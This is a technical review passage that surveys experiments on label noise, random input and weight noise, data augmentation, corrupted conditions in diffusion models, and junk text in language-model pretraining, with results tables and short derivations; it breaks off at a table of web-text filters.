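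Most of these experiments used error rates of 10% or more, so they provide little evidence against a benefit at lower rates. The linear theory suggests that the best rate for a large dataset could be much lower than 10%. A gain from 1% of wrong labels would probably be small, and detecting it would take many repeated runs. The "clean" baselines also contain some natural errors, so they don't show how the networks would perform with no wrong labels.

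### Random and systematic errors

The calculation of how many wrong labels a network can tolerate assumes that errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes. If every mislabelled dog is labelled "cat", "dog" stops being the most common label for dogs at an error rate of 50%, instead of the 90% that applies when errors are spread evenly over ten classes. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* tested this on MNIST with 20 noisy labels for each clean one, concentrating the errors on particular wrong classes to varying degrees. Accuracy stayed close to what it was with evenly spread errors until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the correct one.

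Below that point, a network trained to an exact fit can still reproduce the errors. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, relabelled 30% of the dogs in CIFAR-10 as cats. Their network classified roughly 30% of the dogs in the test set as cats and treated the other classes normally. It reproduced the label proportions in its training data, as a nearest-neighbour method would, even though choosing the most common label would have given the right answer every time.

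Errors that depend on the input are worse, because they can be rare overall but still be the majority for some kinds of input. Suppose 5% of the dog pictures were taken at night and annotators labelled all of those as cats. The error rate among dogs is only 5%, but a network that learns the pattern will misclassify every dog photographed at night. Neither more data from the same annotators nor early stopping would correct this, since those pictures are consistently mislabelled.

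Systematic errors can also help, for a reason unrelated to regularisation. Lee and Barber describe work by Cannings and others on examples near the boundary between two classes, where even the true labels are partly random. If errors there tend to change the less likely label into the more likely one, the altered labels mark the boundary more clearly than the originals. An annotator who labels every borderline example with its most probable class would make such errors. A network could learn more from those labels, but only because the annotator's judgement had added information.

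## Experiments that compare added noise with other regularisers

Most proofs and experiments that favour fresh noise compare it with no regulariser. A more useful comparison is between a network with well-tuned weight decay and the same network with noise added.

### Thirteen kinds of noise on top of tuned weight decay

Ferianc and colleagues made this comparison on eighteen tasks. The networks classified images, tables of measurements and short texts, or predicted numbers from images and tables. For each task, the researchers first tuned the step size and weight decay without noise. They kept those settings and tuned each kind of noise in 50 trials, judging it on held-out training data. Finally they trained the best version three times from different random starts. They added noise in six places:

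- **Inputs:** Gaussian noise; random crops and mirror images; AugMix, which applies a series of image-processing operations; and ODS, which uses the network's own predictions to choose how to alter an input.
- **Labels:** label smoothing, which softens each label.
- **Inputs and labels together:** MixUp, which trains on weighted averages of two examples and their labels, and a version of it for regression.
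- **Activations (the outputs of units):** Gaussian noise and dropout.
- **Weights:** Gaussian noise; DropConnect, which switches off random connections; and shrink-and-perturb, which shrinks all the weights from time to time and adds noise to them.
- **Gradients:** Gaussian noise.

The table gives the percentage of test images that the networks misclassified. TinyImageNet has small pictures in 200 classes. The last column is for test images corrupted with effects such as blur, snow and fog.

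| Added in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.0 | 44.7 | 54.2 | 32.3 |
| Gaussian noise on inputs | 12.0 | 44.3 | 53.3 | 32.0 |
| Gaussian noise on activations | 11.4 | 44.6 | 54.0 | 30.7 |
| Gaussian noise on weights | 10.5 | 43.0 | 54.2 | 30.8 |
| Gaussian noise on gradients | 16.4 | 45.3 | 60.0 | 37.6 |
| Label smoothing | 11.9 | 42.5 | 52.5 | 31.6 |
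| MixUp | 11.0 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 28.4 |
| Dropout | 8.9 | 41.5 | 43.3 | 29.9 |
| Shrink-and-perturb | 10.7 | 35.9 | 49.7 | 32.8 |
| Crops and mirror images | 5.4 | 26.5 | 39.7 | 27.9 |
| AugMix | 7.5 | 30.1 | 42.5 | 18.8 |

Adding plain Gaussian noise to the inputs barely improved image classifiers. The gain exceeded the spread between runs only on TinyImageNet, where it was 0.9 percentage points. The noise likely added little because weight decay already has much of the same effect as the slope penalty in Bishop's theorem. Cropping and mirroring the images lowered the error by 7 to 18 points.

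The tuning was far from perfect. The search range for gradient noise included zero, so a thorough search would have done no worse than training without it. Instead, gradient noise raised the error on all three datasets. The results therefore partly reflect how easy each kind of noise is to tune. Fixing weight decay at the value that suits training without noise may also have disadvantaged some kinds of noise.

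Ferianc and colleagues ranked the methods by averaging over error and measures of how reliable the networks' confidence estimates were. The ranking changed with the type of data.

| Task | Best-ranked kinds of noise |
|---|---|
| Image classification and regression | AugMix, crops and mirror images, dropout |
| Tabular classification | Shrink-and-perturb, label smoothing, dropout |
| Tabular regression | Gaussian noise on weights, activations or inputs |
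| Text classification | Dropout, label smoothing, ODS |

A high rank did not always mean a lower error. No method lowered the error of the image regression networks on ordinary test data. In text classification, dropout raised one network's error on news topics from 35.7% to 39.2%, and label smoothing raised the error of the same type of network on film reviews from 19.2% to 21.8%. Both methods ranked highly in text classification mainly because they improved the confidence estimates. ODS gave the clearest gain in accuracy, about two points on news topics.

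Tabular regression was the only area where plain Gaussian noise performed best. On a yacht dataset, adding it to the inputs reduced the squared error from 0.07 to 0.02, though the spread across baseline runs was as large as the baseline error itself. On three of the other four datasets, the noise left the error unchanged to two decimal places.

### Performance on unfamiliar data and with borrowed settings

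AugMix gave the best results on corrupted images, cutting the CIFAR-10 error from 32.3% to 18.8%. Its image operations resemble some of the corruptions, so Ferianc and colleagues also tested the TinyImageNet networks on black-and-white sketches. AugMix still reduced the error from 89.6% to 83.1%, while crops and mirror images reduced it to 85.9% and Gaussian input noise to 89.3%. In image classification, the methods that most reduced error on ordinary test data were mostly those that most reduced it on corrupted data. The two rankings agreed much less in regression.

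Settings tuned on one dataset sometimes failed badly on another. Shrink-and-perturb improved CIFAR-100 accuracy by nearly nine points when tuned on that dataset, but with settings tuned on CIFAR-10 it raised the average error from 41% to 79%, and results varied hugely between runs. Gradient noise with settings tuned on a house-price dataset raised the squared error on a wine dataset from 0.21 to 311. AugMix transferred well, as did crops and mirror images, which have no strength setting to tune.

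Ferianc and colleagues conclude that the benefits of added noise are hard to transfer between domains such as images and text. The best kind of noise differed between domains, but this is indirect evidence because they moved settings only between datasets or architectures within a domain.

### Randomness and knowledge of the task

Mirroring a photograph changes most of its pixels, usually by much more than a little Gaussian noise would. Mirroring helps because an engineer knows that a mirrored cat is still a cat, and it teaches the network to ignore a large change that doesn't affect the answer. Adding Gaussian noise doesn't draw on any such knowledge, since the noise is equally likely to shift an image in any direction in the space of possible images.

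The knowledge built into an augmentation has to suit the task. Ferianc and colleagues left rotation out of AugMix because one of their tasks was to predict how far an image had been rotated. Crops and mirror images helped more than AugMix on three of the four image datasets but less on the fourth, photographs of house numbers, possibly because a mirrored digit is usually not a digit.

Their tests of combinations suggest that random noise adds little once a network has good augmentation. AugMix with crops and mirror images brought the CIFAR-10 error down to 4.8%. Adding dropout, which had worked well alone, slightly raised the error on all four image classification datasets. When the researchers tuned all the settings jointly, dropout still raised the error on three of the four. The joint search had only 50 trials, and a longer one might have found a better combination.

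Another way to separate the effect of knowledge from that of randomness is to train on a fixed set of altered images. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) made ten randomly cropped or mirrored copies of each CIFAR-10 image before training and used only those. SGD reached 95.2% accuracy with the fixed copies, 95.7% with fresh alterations at every epoch and 90.1% with no alterations, so the fixed copies gave about nine-tenths of the benefit. The rest may not come from randomness either, because the network with fresh alterations trained on 300 versions of each image over 300 epochs, rather than ten. This agrees with the 2022 experiment that measured the benefit of augmentation as an equivalent amount of extra data.

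### Label smoothing as the average of random flips

With cross-entropy loss, the average loss under random label flips is exactly the loss that label smoothing uses. If the network gives class k the probability pₖ, its loss on an example labelled k is −ln pₖ. Suppose there are ten classes and that, at each step, the label is right with probability 0.9 and is each of the nine wrong classes with probability 0.1/9. The average loss is then

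−0.9 ln p(right class) − (0.1/9) × sum of ln p(wrong class)

This is also the loss on a smoothed label that gives 90% to the right class and divides the remaining 10% among the others. The equality holds for any amount of flipping. Both losses are lowest when the network gives the right class a probability of 0.9.

The weights still move differently under flips and smoothing. The gradient with respect to the score for the right class is p − y, where y is the label's value for that class. At p = 0.9, smoothing gives a gradient of zero, so the example stops changing the weights. With flips, the gradient is −0.1 nine times out of ten and +0.9 otherwise. It averages zero, but its standard deviation is 0.3, so the weights keep moving. Such movement can make them drift towards flat solutions. Testing whether this drift is useful in practice would require comparing flips with smoothing at the same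 rate, but Ferianc and colleagues did not test flips.

In their study, smoothing lowered the error by about two points on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet and made no clear difference on CIFAR-10 or the house numbers. It also affected calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. If a network is 80% confident about each of 100 pictures, it should classify 80 of them correctly. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

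| Calibration error (%) | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 13.1 | 8.7 |
| House numbers, corrupted | 15.6 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 16.4 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.8 | 21.6 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 7.4 | 17.1 |
| TinyImageNet | 16.4 | 29.5 |
| TinyImageNet, corrupted | 10.1 | 16.6 |
| TinyImageNet classes, sketches | 8.7 | 5.3 |

On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, smoothing made calibration much worse for both ordinary and corrupted images, though it helped on the sketches. It also improved calibration on the house numbers and on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. This may be because smoothing lowers confidence everywhere, which helps an overconfident network but can leave another one underconfident. An engineer who wants the small gain in accuracy therefore has to check how smoothing affects the confidence estimates.

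### Replacing the randomness of small batches

SGD's random batches are not noise in the data, but they offer a direct test of whether an explicit penalty can replace a random process. Geiping and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using all 50,000 images at every step. With the settings that suited SGD, accuracy fell from 95.7% to 75.4%. They then recovered it in stages, still applying fresh crops and mirror images:

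| Training on the full dataset at every step | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD's settings, 300 steps | 75.4% |
| 3,000 steps and a gentler schedule for the step size | 87.4% |
| The same, with a limit on the length of each gradient | 93.9% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and larger steps | 95.7% |

The penalty came from earlier theoretical work, which had calculated how SGD's finite steps bend its path. For small steps of size η, SGD behaves as if it were minimising

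L(θ) + (η/4) × average over batches of ‖∇L_B(θ)‖²

where ∇L_B is the gradient on one batch. The average of these squared lengths equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance between batches. The penalty therefore favours weights on which the batches agree, and the computer can calculate it without drawing any batch at random. Geiping and colleagues used fixed blocks of 32 images.

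Longer and more stable training recovered about 18 of the 20 lost points before the penalty was added. Most of the apparent benefit of random batches in this experiment therefore came from better optimisation, and regularisation accounted for the last two points. Adding the penalty to ordinary SGD made no significant difference, as one would expect if SGD already had the same effect. Simple random noise was a poor substitute for random batches. Multiplying the full gradient by random factors raised accuracy from 75.4% to only 79.3%, and adding Gaussian noise to the gradient lowered it to 61.4%.

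The recipe worked about as well as SGD on four other image networks. Geiping and colleagues also removed the last source of randomness by combining full-dataset training with ten fixed copies of each image, and reached 95.1% accuracy. They do not recommend using this method in practice, because it takes at least ten times as many passes over the data. All the experiments used CIFAR-10, so it remains unclear whether randomness is also unnecessary for other kinds of data. More recent work by Xu and colleagues on unequal label noise gives further reason to doubt that SGD's randomness always helps.

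### Noise when one network teaches another

Noise can also help for reasons other than reducing overfitting. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) used a teacher network to label a large collection of unlabelled pictures, then trained a student network on those pictures and the original labelled images. The teacher labelled clean pictures, while the student trained with strong augmentation, dropout and stochastic depth, which skips layers at random. After three rounds, the method reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time.

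To find out what the noise contributed, they removed it when training the student on unlabelled images but kept it for labelled ones. The student was the same size as the teacher in these tests.

| ImageNet accuracy | 1.3 million unlabelled pictures | 130 million |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Student with all the noise | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| Student without augmentation | 83.6% | 84.6% |
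| Student without any of the noise | 83.2% | 84.3% |

With the larger collection, noise accounted for 0.8 of the 1.1 points by which the student outperformed its teacher. Xie and colleagues checked the training loss and concluded that the student was not overfitting the unlabelled pictures even without noise. In their explanation, a student given exactly the same input as its teacher can copy the teacher's answers and then has nothing left to learn. Noise makes the task harder, because the student must match the teacher's answer when given only a distorted version of the picture.

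Xie and colleagues did not test whether an explicit penalty could have the same effect. Their experiment also gave no reason to leave data uncleaned, because they discarded images on which a network had low confidence, and adding noise to the teacher made the student worse. Dropout and stochastic depth still helped the student after they removed augmentation. Ferianc and colleagues' later results suggest that such noise may add less in ordinary training on labelled images, where dropout brought little or no benefit beyond that of good augmentation.

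### Networks that come to depend on noise

Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026), in *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, found that switching noise off after training, as engineers normally do, can make a network perform worse. They trained recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in at every step, on tasks such as computing a sine, steering through a maze and keeping track of a position. During training they added fresh Gaussian noise to every unit. The networks often performed best at roughly the training level of noise when it was added before the activation function, but performed best without noise when it was added after.

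The cause lies in how activation functions treat noise. A ReLU unit turns negative inputs into zero. If its input is zero on average and has noise with standard deviation 0.1, the negative half of the noise disappears and the positive half remains. The unit's average output is then

0.1/√(2π) ≈ 0.04

The rest of the network learns to compensate for this average output of 0.04. When the noise is turned off, the unit outputs zero, so the compensation introduces an error. Training pushes units towards the ReLU's threshold because the ReLU blocks about two-thirds of the noise variance there, which makes the network's final output steadier. The ReLU can't block noise added after it, so training with that noise doesn't push units towards the threshold in this way.

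In the sine and similar tasks, more training noise made even the best performance worse, so the noise was not a useful regulariser. It had no overfitting to prevent, because Eckstein and Srinivasan generated new examples throughout training and testing. Noise did keep training stable in the maze task, where training often broke down at lower noise levels.

The same preference appeared in a simple network without feedback. Noise in the training inputs also passes through the first layer's activation functions, so it might cause a similar shift, although the experiments did not test this. If it does, testing only on clean inputs could make training with noise look worse than it is.

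## Experiments on image pretraining with corrupted labels and captions

Wrong labels left in the training data make an image classifier worse at the task those labels are for. The best-known evidence that they can still be useful comes from pretraining, in which a network learns from a large general dataset before being adapted to other tasks. Two studies by overlapping groups of researchers found that some results improved when a few per cent of the labels or captions in the pretraining data were wrong.

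### Wrong labels and accuracy on other tasks

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, pretrained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, either to sort ImageNet's photographs into 1,000 classes or to match 15 million web pictures with their captions, as CLIP does. They corrupted 0, 5, 10, 20 or 30% of each dataset by changing class labels at random or swapping captions between pictures. The errors replaced the correct labels and captions and stayed the same throughout training.

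They then froze each network and fitted a linear classifier to its features, the numbers its last layer produces for an image. The in-domain tests used 14 datasets, including ones of pets, cars and satellite images. For the out-of-domain tests, they fitted the classifier to photographs or sketches and tested it on other styles, such as clip art. They also tested the caption-trained networks on six variants of ImageNet.

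In-domain accuracy rose with 5 or 10% noise and fell with more. On every one of the 14 datasets, a network pretrained with 5 or 10% noise did better than the clean one. Out-of-domain accuracy fell as soon as there was any noise. So did accuracy on ImageNet itself:

| Wrong labels or captions | Trained on ImageNet labels | Trained on captions, no fitting to ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 32.6% |
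| 5% | 79.2% | 30.9% |
| 10% | 78.6% | 29.5% |
| 20% | 76.3% | 27.7% |
| 30% | 73.1% | 26.5% |

The noise therefore made the networks' features more useful for some other tasks, but did not help the networks generalise on the task they were trained for. The ImageNet recipe already included weight decay, label smoothing, MixUp and strong augmentation, so this is a rare case of frozen noise helping a network that had other regularisers. However, the recipe came from earlier work aimed at ImageNet accuracy, so different amounts of weight decay or label smoothing might have made the clean network's features just as useful for those other tasks.

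### The spread of the features

Chen and colleagues explain the results by how widely the features spread. Put the features of many pictures in a table, with one row per picture. A singular value decomposition breaks this table into independent directions, and the singular value σᵢ measures how much of the table lies along direction i. If pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values, the spread is the entropy

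−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Singular values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 have an entropy of 0.94, and the largest makes up 70% of their sum. If the values are instead 4, 2, 2 and 2, the entropy rises to 1.33, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four directions, and the largest value's share falls to 40%.

The proposed explanation is that a network uses more directions in feature space when it has to fit wrong labels during pretraining. With a little noise, the extra directions give a new classifier more useful features. With more noise, they mostly hold memorised errors. Out-of-domain performance falls because the largest direction shrinks, and earlier research had linked the size of that direction to how well features transfer.

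This explanation is incomplete, because entropy kept rising at noise levels where in-domain accuracy was already falling. Entropy also does not measure whether a direction is useful or reflects a memorised error. Adding a small two-layer network on top of the frozen features generally improved in-domain results even though it reduced the entropy.

A better test is to change the spread directly. Chen and colleagues trained the small two-layer network with three penalties. One keeps the network's outputs close to the original features, another discourages different outputs from carrying the same information, and the third strengthens the largest direction. The table gives average accuracy on the in-domain tasks.

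| Pretraining data | Penalties | Clean | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | None | 73.96 | 73.97 | 73.13 |
| ImageNet labels | Against shared information only | 74.41 | 74.20 | 73.98 |
| ImageNet labels | All three | 75.06 | 74.87 | 74.27 |
| Captions | None | 66.11 | 66.19 | 65.93 |
| Captions | Against shared information only | 66.51 | 66.47 | 66.12 |
| Captions | All three | 67.34 | 67.44 | 66.95 |

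The penalty against shared information was enough to put the clean network ahead. With all three penalties, the clean network led by 0.19 points on ImageNet labels, while the 5% network still led by 0.10 points on captions. In both cases, the clean network with penalties beat the 5% network without them by about 1.1 points. An explicit regulariser applied after pretraining can therefore help more than wrong labels.

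### How much depends on the final classifier

Even without penalties, the advantage of 5% noise in that table is only 0.01 points for ImageNet labels and 0.08 for captions. The advantage may have looked larger with linear classifiers because Chen and colleagues fitted those with no weight decay and the same step size for every dataset. The flower dataset has 2,040 training pictures and ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, so a linear fit without a penalty is close to its double-descent peak. Tuned weight decay might have helped the clean network more than the noisy ones. But small datasets cannot be the whole explanation, because the noisy networks also did better on tasks with more than 70,000 training pictures.

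The advantage also shrinks when engineers adapt more of the network. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models*, added a vision transformer and two further ways of adapting the pretrained networks. Both the in-domain gain and the out-of-domain loss were smaller with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, than with a linear classifier, and they were smaller still when all the weights were trainable. For ResNet-50 the differences were "no longer prominent", but for the larger transformer a clear gap remained.

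The same study tested the ImageNet networks on finding and outlining objects in photographs. With 5% noise, three of the four methods improved by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, and the fourth improved from 32.2 to 32.7. Chen and colleagues fitted each classifier with three random seeds, but they give a single pretraining result for each noise level. Because the three classifiers use the same frozen network, they do not show how much the features would vary with another pretraining run, which matters for gains as small as 0.1 points.

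### Wrong conditions in image generators

The gains were larger in diffusion models, which generate images by starting from pure random static and removing it in steps. During training, the computer adds static to a picture, and the network predicts that static from the damaged picture and a condition, which is a class label or a caption. A wrong condition is therefore input noise, and the static that the network is trained to predict is always correct.

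Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, trained more than 50 such models on ImageNet and on about three million captioned web pictures, with up to 20% of the conditions wrong. They generated 50,000 pictures from each model and compared them with real ones, using several measures:

- **Fréchet inception distance (FID)** compares the features that an image classifier computes for real and generated pictures. It fits a Gaussian to each set and measures the distance between the two, so lower is better.
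- **Inception score** is high when a classifier recognises each generated picture confidently and the pictures cover many classes.
- **Precision** is the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, and **recall** is the share of real pictures that resemble generated ones.
- **Entropy**, computed here on a compressed version of the pictures, measures their diversity.

Almost every measure improved with slight corruption, which Chen and colleagues define as up to 7.5%, and got worse with heavier corruption. The models also produced fewer near-copies of their training images. The pattern held for three types of model, for label errors confined to a subset of classes, and for captions that GPT-4 had rewritten to contain mistakes. It also held after the researchers adapted the models to follow outlines or segmentation maps.

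The benefit of label noise appeared only after some training. On ImageNet, the clean model had an FID of 20.9 after 50,000 steps, and the model trained with 2.5% wrong labels had 21.2. After 150,000 steps, the clean model had an FID of 10.1 and the noisy one 9.0. Both were still improving, so the comparison does not show which would be better after much longer training.

### The theorem on diversity

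Chen and colleagues support the experiments with a simplified model in which the pictures in each class follow a Gaussian distribution and the network is linear within each class. The condition enters as an embedding, a list of numbers representing the class, and training adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation γ to it. Averaging over this noise adds

γ² × sum of the squared weights that read the embedding

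to the loss. This is a ridge penalty, as in the linear case of Bishop's theorem, so explicit weight decay on those weights would have exactly the same effect.

The penalty makes the model rely less on the class. In one dimension, suppose the training examples of a class have mean m and variance v. Without noise, the model generates new examples with the same mean and variance. With noise, they have

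mean m/(1 + γ²) and variance v + γ²m²/(1 + γ²)

If m is 2, v is 1 and γ is 0.5, the mean falls to 1.6 and the variance rises to 1.8, which raises the entropy by ½ ln 1.8, or about 0.29. The generated examples are more diverse, but their mean is wrong.

According to the theorem, entropy rises by an amount of order γ²d for images with d dimensions. This result depends on a mistake in the proof, which replaces the matrix mmᵀ with ‖m‖² times the identity and so adds the extra variance in every direction instead of only in the direction of the class mean m. With the mistake corrected, the entropy still rises, but by an amount that does not grow with d when the length of the mean is fixed.

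Entropy rises with any amount of noise, so it cannot explain why slight corruption is best. Under a second theorem, a small γ brings the generated distribution closer to the true one, because shrinking an uncertain estimate can reduce its error. The theorem applies only when γ is at most about 1/√n, where n is the number of examples in a class. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 pictures, which limits γ to about 0.03. At that level, the expected squared error in the class mean falls by less than 0.2%, while the measured FID fell by about 11% with frozen label flips. Both theorems also concern fresh noise, so they do not directly cover wrong labels that stay in the dataset.

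### Fresh perturbations and other regularisers

The theory led Chen and colleagues to a method they call condition embedding perturbation. It leaves the labels alone and adds a small random vector to every embedding at every training step. They compared it with several alternatives on ImageNet:

| Added to training on clean labels | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
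| Nothing | 9.44 | 138.5 |
| Frozen label flips | 8.44 | 140.3 |
| Fresh label flips | 8.13 | 143.1 |
| Dropout | 8.67 | 145.8 |
| Label smoothing | 8.49 | 146.3 |
| Frozen perturbations | 7.94 | 154.5 |
| Fresh uniform perturbations | 7.00 | 170.7 |
| Fresh Gaussian perturbations | 6.91 | 180.8 |

Label smoothing lowered the FID about as much as frozen flips did and raised the inception score more. Fresh noise did better than frozen noise for both flips and perturbations. For perturbations, part of the difference may come from the amount of noise, because the frozen version altered only selected examples and the fresh version altered all of them. Even so, the results suggest that cleaning the labels and then adding fresh noise works better than leaving errors in place.

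Fresh perturbations also helped a transformer-based model with 675 million weights, lowering its FID from 6.76 to 5.51. A model distilled from the image generator Stable Diffusion improved less, from 23.59 to 22.91. The tables don't report variation between training runs, but the models improved consistently, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger gains.

### Label flips and label-dropping

Diffusion models of this kind already train with a form of fresh condition noise. For a random share of examples, often about one in ten, training replaces the label with an empty one. The network thus learns to predict the static both with a label, as ε(y), and without one, as ε(∅). When generating a picture, it combines the two:

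ε(∅) + s[ε(y) − ε(∅)]

The guidance scale s is usually above 1, which exaggerates the label's effect. A high scale gives more typical pictures of the class but less variety.

Random label flips partly undo this exaggeration. If a share ρ of the labels is random, then a share ρ of the pictures labelled "dog" could show anything, and the rest show dogs. Early in generation, when the picture is almost pure static, a network trained on this mixture predicts roughly (1 − ρ)ε(dog) + ρε(∅). Substituting this into the formula replaces s with s(1 − ρ), so 5% of random labels would lower a scale of 2 to about 1.9. Some of the extra diversity could therefore come from weaker guidance.

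Chen and colleagues varied the guidance scale from 1.5 to 10, and slight corruption still gave a better balance between FID and inception score, so weaker guidance is not the whole explanation. But none of their comparisons varies how often training drops the label, so it remains possible that the clean models did worse because their labels were dropped too rarely.

### Later tests

The closest follow-up is *Corruption-Aware Training of Latent Video Diffusion Models for Robust Text-to-Video Generation* (Maduabuchi, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The team, which includes several of the same researchers, trained 73 versions of a video model with about 2.3 billion weights, adding different kinds of noise to the captions or their embeddings. They conclude that the plain Gaussian and uniform noise used for images fails for video, but their results are more mixed. The table shows a video version of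 FID for Gaussian noise, where lower is better.

| Test dataset | Clean | Best of six noise levels | Worst of six | Levels better than clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVid-2M | 520 | 400 | 573 | 5 |
| MSR-VTT | 543 | 445 | 664 | 3 |
| MSVD | 602 | 453 | 741 | 4 |
| UCF-101 | 502 | 615 | 677 | 0 |

On WebVid-2M, the score was 573 at a noise level of 5% and 442 at 7.5%. Such large jumps between neighbouring levels suggest that the results vary a lot from run to run, in which case choosing the best of six levels exaggerates the benefit. On UCF-101, a collection of videos of human actions, Gaussian and uniform noise made the model worse at every level. Noise confined to the main directions of variation in the embeddings improved the UCF-101 score to 440, but another way of shaping the noise worked best on the other three datasets.

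Adding fresh noise to captions can reduce the copying of training images. *FPAN* (2025) added Gaussian noise to each word's embedding and found overfitting at low strengths, a good fit between 0.7 and 1.7, and underfitting above that. This is consistent with noise acting as a regulariser, although the noise here again changes at every step.

Noise does not always help. According to *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions* (2025), ordinary training with very noisy conditions gives users poor control over what the model generates. *On the Design Space of Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing random words as data augmentation made the output of text diffusion models less diverse, the opposite of the effect on images.

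No independent group appears to have repeated either experiment on frozen errors with several pretraining runs per noise level, or tested frozen errors in much larger image models than the original studies used.

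## Experiments on language-model pretraining with junk text

Developers of language models usually throw away most of the web text they collect. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used filtered dataset, keeps only about 2% of its raw text. The discarded text includes garbled characters, menus, spam and other languages, but also a good deal of ordinary English prose. If junk text worked as a regulariser, some of this filtering would make models worse. Experiments that leave junk in, or add more of it, have found that large models tolerate it well, but have found much less evidence that it regularises them.

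### Random tokens in GPT-2's training text

Ru and colleagues trained copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, on OpenWebText, which contains 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages. For the noisy versions, they added sequences of random tokens, which made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. They made about 100 of the tokens more common than the others to imitate the gibberish that web crawlers produce when they decode a page wrongly.

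Every model trained for 300,000 steps of 655,360 tokens each, or 197 billion tokens in total. The clean model therefore made about 25 passes over its data, and the model with 20% noise made about 20. The random tokens stayed the same at every pass, but there were too many for a model to memorise them all. At 5% noise the dataset has about 420 million random tokens, which would take up to 6.6 billion bits to store, while the weights hold at most 4 billion bits, at 32 bits each. The model's loss on the random tokens fell very slowly during training, so the repeated noise acted much like noise redrawn at every pass.

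On clean text from the same source, the loss was about 0.2% higher with 5% noise and 1% higher with 20%. The clean loss was roughly 2.9, so the 1% rise means the model typically gave the correct next token about 3% less probability. In a version of GPT-2 six times as large, 5% noise raised the loss from 2.82 to 2.83 after 100,000 steps. The noise didn't lower the loss on OpenWebText even though a regulariser had a fair chance to help, since the models were trained on the same data many times and Ru and colleagues used a fixed, untuned weight decay of 0.1.

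They also froze each model and fitted a classifier to its features for four text-classification tasks. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Random tokens | Linear classifier | Small two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| 1% | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| 5% | 71.1% | 70.9% |
| 20% | 71.3% | 71.3% |

Repeated fits often differed by more than half a point on a single task, and the averages neither rose nor fell steadily as the noise increased. An explicit penalty that makes the classifier's gradients similar for the original features and slightly perturbed ones had a larger effect than the noise. It raised the clean model's average with a linear classifier from 71.2% to 71.9%.

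The only result in favour of noise is that the models trained with random tokens had a lower loss than the clean model on text from other sources, namely arXiv and Wikipedia articles. This is the reverse of the pattern in image pretraining, where slight label noise helped in-domain and hurt out-of-domain. Ru and colleagues suggest that noise may make models more robust. The noisy models may instead have adapted less closely to the style of OpenWebText because they made fewer passes over it. Testing a clean model stopped after 20 passes would show which explanation is right. Chance is also hard to rule out, because there was only one pretraining run at each noise level.

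### Why random text does little harm

The explanation Ru and colleagues offer starts from the assumption that real text and gibberish never begin in the same way. A model can then tell from the preceding tokens which kind of text it is reading. If α is the share of noise, the loss on the mixture splits into two separate parts:

α × loss on noise + (1 − α) × loss on real text

A network with unlimited capacity could minimise each part without affecting the other. A real network may have to give up some accuracy on real text to predict the noise better. Let p_c and p_n be the typical probabilities that a model trained on clean text gives to the correct next token in real text and in noise. Suppose that raising p_n by a small amount lowers p_c by k times that amount. Ru and colleagues prove that the noise leaves the best model unchanged if

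α ≤ kp_n/(p_c + kp_n)

A loss of 2.9 corresponds to a p_c of about 0.055. With about 50,000 possible tokens, p_n is at most around 0.00002 for uniformly random noise. Therefore, k must be at least about 700 for 20% noise to leave the best model unchanged. Ru and colleagues measured k during training and found it far above 1, but the theory does not predict its value, so the result only partly explains the small harm.

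The theory predicts that noise that is easier to predict, and so has a higher p_n, should do less damage. They tested this by drawing token numbers from a narrow bell curve instead of a nearly uniform distribution. As predicted, the loss on real text was lower than with ordinary random tokens. However, the average accuracy of the linear classifiers fell to 69.8%. With the small two-layer network, it was 71.1%, about the same as for the clean model.

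A different calculation limits the harm without assuming that text and noise begin differently. An ideal model of the mixture gives every real passage at least 1 − α times the probability that an ideal model of real text would give it. Its extra loss, added up over the whole passage, is therefore at most

−ln(1 − α)

If the network and its training had no limits, 20% noise would raise the loss by at most 0.22 per passage. GPT-2 reads passages of 1,024 tokens, so that is at most about 0.0002 per token. The measured rise was about 0.03, more than a hundred times as large. Nearly all of it must come from the limits of the network and its training, including having a fifth less real text to train on because noise replaced it.

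Both arguments explain why a model can tolerate noise, but not how noise could improve its predictions on real text. The better the model separates noise from real text, the less the noise can affect what it learns from the real text.

### An unfiltered web sample against five filters

Mohri and colleagues asked which dataset produces the best model when computing power is not a constraint. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and applied five standard filters to it.

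| Filter | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Little repetition within the document | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English, according to a classifier | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, then removal of duplicates and a quality classifier) | 2.1% | 14 million |

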